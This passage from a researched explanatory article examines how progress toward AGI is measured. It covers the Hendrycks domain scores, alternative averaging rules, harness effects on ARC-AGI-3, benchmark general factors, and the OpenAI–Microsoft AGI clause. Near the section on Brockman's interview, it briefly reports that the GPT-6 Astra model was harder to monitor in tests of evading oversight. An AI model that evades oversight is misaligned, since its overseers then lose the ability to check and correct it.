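| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
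| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat pattern that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
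| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Graders divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has five parts worth two points each. GPT-4 earned both points for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, while GPT-5 earned all ten. GPT-5 also earned ten points for vision and hearing, where GPT-4 earned none, and this accounts for a third of GPT-5's 30-point lead.

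Neither model could store anything from its recent experience for the long term. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, and compare it to amnesia. Users compensate by putting whole documents into the model's context window, the text it can consult at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide a weakness without removing it. Context windows need a lot of computation when they are very full, and they don't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience.

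A fixed list of abilities prevents a company from declaring AGI based on whatever its model does best. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the score with this, but notes that it measures coverage of the ten domains and doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. A developer could in principle raise the score by training separately for every item. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by telling graders to rephrase questions and use new ones, and by describing tasks instead of fixing a set of questions. As a result, two graders may reach different totals.

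A list that describes differences between people may not suit machines. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists took decades to find tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need different tests, just as children and adults do. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition and social cognition among their ten proposed faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed the same weight as reasoning, though they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

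Some of these choices matter little. The standard CHC list counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them and averaging the resulting nine domains would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 61%.

No scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it doesn't measure the progress of later models.

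### How the averaging rule changes the result

The total is a plain average, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by a zero in one domain, and they recommend publishing the scores for every domain. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system has to be competent in every domain, and therefore replaces the average.

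Several kinds of average penalise unevenness. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, the plain average is 50%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is 30%. The harmonic mean, which gives still more influence to the low score, is 18%. All three belong to one family, in which a single number, p, sets how far a strength can offset a weakness:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

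Here s₁ to s_n are the domain scores. Setting p = 1 gives the plain average, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the limit as p approaches 0 gives the geometric mean. Fourati's overall score is the average of AGI_p over p from −1 to 1.

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
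| Fourati's overall score | 7% | 24% |

The 57% and 24% scores for GPT-5's progress toward AGI use the same test results, apart from a one-point difference in its plain average. They differ mainly because they average those results in different ways.

The result of Fourati's rule also depends heavily on how it treats zeros. Any zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million, a value meant to be negligible. With a floor of 1%, the same formula would give GPT-5 about 36% instead of 24%, and there is no psychological reason to prefer either floor. The rule is also very sensitive to changes near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose score for memory storage rises from 0% to 30% while everything else stays the same. Its plain average would rise from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

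Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, since the 18% and the 24% measure different things and could be close by chance.

The better rule depends on what the score is for. Drexler's imagined expert, who solves problems brilliantly but can no longer form lasting memories, would score 90% by the plain average and about 25% by Fourati's geometric mean. The geometric mean might be more useful to an employer looking for someone to run a long project, and the plain average to a patient who needs a diagnosis today. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each domain, where it gives odd results. GPT-5 gets full marks for transcribing speech, but its hearing score falls from 60% to almost nothing because it fails at rhythm and judging music, even though many well-educated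 adults can't sing in tune either.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-AGI as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, a category in which GPT-5 lost only three of the ten points. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, considers such reasoning central to AGI. It follows Chollet's definition of intelligence in defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

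Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes or extending a line until it hits an obstacle. The test taker works out the rule from these examples and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help much.

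Models can now solve most of the puzzles in both versions. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts allowed at each puzzle and a cost of $11.65 per puzzle. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 54.2%, compared with 17.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

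ARC Prize then switched from static puzzles to small video games in ARC-AGI-3, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation wanted to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to discover a goal, none of which a static puzzle requires. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, and each level combines the game's rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private ones for a competition.

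The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the organisers count a player's actions on each completed level, divide the human baseline by that count, and square the result. If people needed 20 actions and a model takes 40, the model earns 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes "triangular" weights that make the first level of a six-level game worth less than 5% of the total, so a model that learns the controls and then gets stuck will score close to zero.

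Early scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% in a different harness.

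### What the harness contributed

OpenAI had found out a few weeks earlier how much the harness affects scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI employees, describes their surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at puzzle games after finishing Pokémon FireRed. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long.

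The OpenAI researchers changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised a long history ("compaction") instead of having it deleted. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but both runs used the same model and games, so the comparison isolates the harness's effect well.

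ARC Prize then ran its own comparison with Astra. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI recommends for its own products.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
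| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with the most reasoning in the Standard harness. The best run in the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The adapter run still cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

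Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW made the same comparison, and that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise. Better software also helps other models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

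There is a good case for both scores. The Standard harness treats all companies alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A model that loses its reasoning after each move is more like a person who has to leave notes for a successor, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how people played. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count compaction as another capability contortion. Compaction was enough for games that people finish in minutes, but may not be for a job that takes months.

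The 99.9% is also the best of six results in the adapter. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, but the published announcement gave 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean running evaluations repeatedly under different conditions in search of the highest score. The practice made little difference here, since all six results were above 96%, but it could badly mislead people on a benchmark where the settings matter more.

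### What mastering the games shows

Astra learned the games with less trial and error than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. It now says that frontier models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

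The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that the games are within human reach, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record positions, rules and plans, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added others for combat and moving guards. This looks like building a model of an unfamiliar situation, which is what the benchmark was designed to detect.

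A score based on counting actions does not reflect how long a model thinks between moves or how much experience it acquired in training. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account, so the score measures only part of what he defines. Hardware also affects scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports a score of 16.53 on the private competition games, where a system runs on a single graphics chip for up to nine hours without an internet connection.

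When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After testing Astra, it similarly said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do. TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Another reason for caution is that ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", which are not a fair sample of what people do. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% even though people could use it to write software, so the low score did not mean that it had almost no general ability. By the same reasoning, Astra's score of 99.9% shows only that it has closed one particular gap. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation for the next version.

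Other tests gave less impressive results. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61 on the version in use at the time, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW reports that Astra did worse than Sol on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index the next day, so the tie may not mean much. But a model that had gained in some general ability should not have done worse in so many areas.

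### Why benchmark scores rise together

Astra's mixed results are unusual, because a model that does well on one benchmark normally does well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the same models do well in every column, one number per model can predict most of the table. That number is called a general factor, and its strength is the share of the variation in scores that it explains.

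In people, a single factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a share of about 66% in 2024, using 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. In Krakauer's own analysis, one factor explains 90% of the variation among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

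Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that one factor explains about half the variation in a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. It has also compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation, where 1 means an identical order, is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and falls only to 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Based on such results, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

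But researchers don't agree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and other colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. A battery of mostly exam questions tends to produce one factor because exam questions resemble one another.

The general factor could arise without any shared ability, so it does not prove that general intelligence is one property. Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write training problems in mathematics and lawyers to write them in law, and doubles both budgets every year. Scores in the two subjects will rise together from one model to the next, even if nothing the models learn about mathematics helps them with law. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs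 all the scores, so developers who improve it improve everything.

The correlations look the same in both cases. Epoch AI also warns that they depend on which models are in the sample. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years automatically produces high correlations.

Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting the expected score for a model of that date from each model's score. The general factor then explained 77% of the remaining variation, down from 90%, so the passage of time is not the whole explanation. But the correction doesn't remove other possible causes. Two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training budget, and a bigger budget can improve results in every subject. Krakauer also points out that most LLMs learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

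Ilić and Gignac thought the common factor resembled what psychologists call crystallised ability, meaning acquired knowledge and skill. They found little evidence of fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. They therefore proposed the term "artificial general achievement". Their data predate the models that reason at length before answering, so the conclusion may not hold for Astra.

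There are also signs that the general factor is weakening. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, Krakauer finds that one factor explains 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, it explains 64%. He concludes that AI is developing towards a variety of specialised abilities rather than towards AGI. However, the later group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

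Epoch AI found something similar in its own data. After removing the general factor, it noticed a weaker pattern in which some models did well at using computers and doing office tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Claude, so it was named "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, which apparently had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

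A better test would check whether the general factor predicts scores on a task that no developer had trained for. Epoch AI proposes this but notes that outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Chess may come close to being such a task, and the general models did far worse at it than their other results would suggest. A more direct test would train a model on only one subject and measure how its scores on other subjects change.

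If the contingent explanation is right, companies will have to pay separately for each new skill. They may be able to afford that for a long time, and the resulting system could still be very broad.

No one can say how large a step in general capability is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, because the units come from the assumptions behind the scale. The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can show that one model is ahead of another, but not that it is twice as capable or halfway to a human level.

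### The museum that contains everything

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After several rooms of oddly sorted objects, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and ends up outside.

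Researchers had come to treat high scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as progress towards seeing or understanding language in general. Raji and colleagues objected that every dataset is finite and reflects the time, place and purposes of its makers. ImageNet can show how well a program assigns certain labels to certain pictures, but adding more pictures would not make it a test of vision in general, because nobody has specified everything that vision includes. Raji and colleagues recommended testing systems for particular uses and stating the limits of each test.

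Taken too far, this objection would rule out most examinations. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it helps predict how a person will drive on others because examiners know roughly what driving involves and people who can manage those streets can usually manage the rest. Tests of AGI don't meet the first condition, since nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to draw a fair sample. They may not meet the second either, because a machine's skill at some tasks may not predict its skill at others as well as a person's does.

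The Hendrycks score avoids part of the problem because it is based on descriptions of tasks rather than a particular dataset, though its authors concede that their knowledge questions are "necessarily selective". ARC Prize replaces each version of its benchmark when models master it. This keeps the test useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means the foundation doesn't have to say which version, if any, would be the last.

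### Whether behaviour is enough

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, the four scholars at UC San Diego who say that AGI is already here, don't rely on any single test. According to Johnson's account for the university, they weigh the evidence in three tiers, as people do when they judge one another:

- The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation, the level of the Turing test. In a 2025 study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
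- The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that current LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any human meets it. They spend most of the rest of their argument rejecting other requirements. They don't think hallucination, the invention of false information, rules out intelligence, because people also have false memories and biases. Nor do they think a body is necessary, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also hold that a system can be intelligent without being autonomous.

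These replies work against anyone who expects an AGI to be perfect, but the evidence from olympiads is weaker. A teenager who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly follow a recipe, plan a trip and notice when a friend is upset, because human abilities tend to be correlated. We can infer the same from a model's medal only if its abilities are correlated for a similar reason, and the correlations between benchmark scores don't establish that.

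In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the four scholars have changed the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which a list of successes on known tests doesn't show. Companies train models on material that closely resembles the tests, and small changes to medical questions can turn a model's confident answers into fluent nonsense.

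Their deeper objection is that the same behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even if they had never seen the photograph before, but nobody concluded that they understood people as humans do. In a newer study, LLMs and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

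Both examples are good reasons to distrust a narrow test, but they don't show that behaviour can never be enough. The models and the people in the news study did behave differently, which the researchers found by looking at uncertain cases as well as clear ones. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which would count any system that scored 100% as an AGI, whatever happened inside it. The dispute is therefore better understood as being about how varied and unfamiliar the tests must be.

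In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects behavioural evidence. He argues that engineers built LLMs to predict text and that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do. Nobody has such an explanation for the human mind. He would accept that a system is AGI only if it showed cognitive behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

That standard seems impossible to meet, since some mechanism accounts for the behaviour of every physical system. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. The fact that a model learned by predicting text also explains very little about how it proves a theorem. Bergen, one of the four scholars, says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful".

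Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also made factual claims about what LLMs could not do, and models released since then have changed several of them:

| Claim in the reply | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning | Much weaker now, at least for games: Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter |
| They depend heavily on people to set up and correct their work | Weaker: nobody told Astra the rules or goals of the games, though its score depended on the harness |
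| Their proofs of open problems recombine known methods, and some of those problems were merely obscure | Obscurity no longer explains all of them: OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture |
| They are unreliable when uncertain | Still supported: Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, down from Sol's 92% |
| They lack lasting goals of their own | Not tested by any of these results |

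The cycle double cover conjecture is a well-known problem in graph theory from the 1970s. OpenAI reports the solution in a single sentence, and solving it doesn't by itself show that the method was new. The reply's economic evidence is harder to update. It includes an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which nobody can check yet, and 2023 studies of occupations, done when GPT-4 was new.

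The reliability results are the most awkward for Chen and his colleagues. People make mistakes too, as they say, but a competent professional usually has some idea of when to say "I don't know". Live Science reports a hallucination rate for Astra of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test, alongside the 51% from Artificial Analysis. Tests that differ in difficulty can easily produce such a gap, but which test is more like the job matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised.

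## Company documents and statements that use the term AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a business agreement that depended on whether AGI had been achieved, although no test has settled whether any system is an AGI. Microsoft could use and sell OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived, so someone would eventually have had to decide when that had happened. The published terms and press reports about the private ones show how much the AGI label mattered to each company.

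### The Charter and the first Microsoft deal

In its 2018 Charter, before it had tied any financial terms to AGI, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise was meant to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions.

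In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise capital and, according to Fortune (2019), capped its first backers' profits at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing power, but that building a product "would mean changing our focus". It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could choose whether to license a technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission.

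The limit of the deal therefore depended on what counted as AGI, which Brockman defined in two ways that year. Writing with Sutskever, he used the Charter's economic standard. In the Microsoft announcement, which he signed alone, he wrote that an AGI would master more fields than any one person, at the level of a world expert in each, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system could meet the economic standard without being able to compose like Bach. The difference hardly mattered in 2019, when no system was close to meeting either definition.

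### A threshold measured in profits

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had said publicly by 2023 that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", using the Charter's definition. Their decision would exclude such a system, potentially OpenAI's most valuable technology, from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The arrangement was meant to let investors profit from everything OpenAI built on the way to AGI, while keeping AGI itself under the control of a nonprofit that had declared a primary duty to humanity.

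In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed on a different definition of AGI, according to a December 2024 report by The Information quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). According to documents OpenAI had given investors, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

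This is a poor definition of intelligence. A popular enough search engine could meet it, and a machine with every human ability could fail to meet it if competitors sold equally good machines for almost nothing. The definition makes more sense as a term in an investment contract, because it let the investors keep their access until the technology could repay them. Applying it still required judgement, since the "ability" to generate profits is a forecast that two companies could easily dispute.

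OpenAI thus gave the public one definition of AGI and its investors another. Sceptics can fairly take this as evidence that the word's meaning changed to suit the occasion. A believer can reply that contracts often use a measurable stand-in for something hard to define, and that this doesn't make the thing less real. Insurers, for example, write off a car when repairs would cost more than it is worth. But that rule at least concerns damage to the car, whereas the profit threshold depended on prices, competition and demand as well as on what the system could do.

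### What each company stood to gain or lose

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this power as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by then, and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The two companies signed new terms that month. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI's announcement (2025) named no panel members and gave no standard for them to apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", but again did not disclose it. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms.

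| Subject | October 2025 terms | Who would have gained from AGI | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | End when the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including sales of OpenAI's programming interface (API) through its Azure cloud | End at AGI | OpenAI | No exclusivity |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI | No mention in the announcement |
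| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Runs through 2032, before and after AGI | Neither | Runs through 2032 |
| Computing thresholds for Microsoft if it uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Apply until OpenAI declares AGI | Probably Microsoft | No mention in the announcement |

Under the October terms, OpenAI had the most to gain from a verified declaration. It could have stopped sharing its revenue and offered its API through other cloud companies. Microsoft would have lost that income and its exclusive right to host the API, but it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. If news of AGI had raised OpenAI's value by 10%, the stake would have gained about $13.5 billion, which might have made up for much of the loss.

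The October terms also abandoned the principle behind the 2019 deal, which had excluded AGI from Microsoft's license. OpenAI now licensed models to Microsoft through 2032 even if they passed the AGI threshold, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". If OpenAI meant what it wrote in its Charter, the public also had an interest in the original exclusion.

The April terms removed the remaining link. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is no longer in effect, as does The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft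 thought might breach their contract.

The companies replaced AGI, an event they could not define, with dates and a cap, which are much easier to plan around. No discovery about AGI had made the clause obsolete. The change gives sceptics a good example of how badly the term works when people must act on it. But the companies had trouble identifying a threshold, and that does not show how capable the systems were or would become.

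### Executives back away from the word

Several executives criticized the term while Microsoft's rights still depended on it. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects their remarks. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he had "always disliked" it, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, called it "outdated". Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, described it as marketing "hypnosis". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not expect anyone to achieve AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" any time soon, and dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking".

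Gizmodo suspects that the companies were lowering expectations because LLMs cannot reach AGI. This guess about motives fits some of the speakers better than others. Nadella's company would have lost money and exclusive rights if AGI had arrived, so he had a reason to insist on a demanding definition whatever he thought of LLMs. Altman's company would have gained, yet he called the word unhelpful. Dario Amodei preferred the term "powerful AI" but kept the ambition to build it.

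No single term replaced AGI. In a Stratechery interview about OpenAI's developer conference (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*), Altman said that the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". Gizmodo notes that OpenAI also began to talk about AI that can do research autonomously. This goal is narrower than AGI and easier to check, because outsiders can ask which research the system did and how much help it needed.

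The change also appears in OpenAI's statements of principle. The Charter uses "AGI" 12 times. According to the Demystify blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), the principles that Altman published in April 2026, a day before the new Microsoft terms, use it twice and refer to "AI across the board". They also leave out the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is closer to AGI. This omission matters more than the word count, because OpenAI could have lost its business by keeping the promise.

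OpenAI president Greg Brockman was still using the term in spring 2026. He told Big Technology, in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI."

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman said that people might later date the arrival of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

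A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler, a technology writer, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's words could also describe a goal that people share without agreeing on its limits.

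Brockman did give reasons in remarks carried by Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*: the models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for 100 years, and people could also use them to speed up the economy and help in their personal lives. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had become "almost this blurry thing". He cared whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs, not whether it stored memories in its network or wrote them down in a scratchpad.

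Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Brockman about whether to count workarounds for missing memory. They treat these workarounds as hiding the weakness, whereas Brockman thinks written notes have gone "unreasonably far" and that how a system remembers is a detail. He may be right for someone who wants the system to do a job, as long as the notes still work after months of use. The short games of ARC-AGI-3 do not test that.

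The interviewer also asked whether OpenAI presented AI as a tool for marketing reasons. Brockman replied that human judgement, oversight and control were critical "to maintain forever". Yet the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous", and Fried describes Astra as designed to work directly inside software rather than only recommend a person's next step. By the usual distinction, Astra is an agent, though its makers call it a tool. Brockman's position is consistent, since people can supervise an agent, but the word "tool" suggests that supervision is built in. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

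Days before the launch, Altman had said on the Sources podcast that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term", and added, "I was going to say it's like an irrelevant marketing term." Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* sets this beside Brockman's claim to show that OpenAI was announcing a threshold while admitting that it was hard to define. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can think that a machine is extraordinarily capable and also that "AGI" is a bad name for it.

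Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported for Fox Business that the Nvidia chief executive had declared the arrival of AGI. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces his post on X, which says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and continues: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." The post ends by announcing another 400,000 processors. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that between the two declarations he dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.

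### Checking the claims

The AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, examined both declarations a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither Brockman nor Huang "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI". Brockman's remarks about learning and adapting come closest to a definition, but he did not say how much a system must learn or how anyone would test it. The society's finding is more telling than the same complaint from a sceptic, because the society exists to promote research on AGI and has no obvious reason to belittle the idea.

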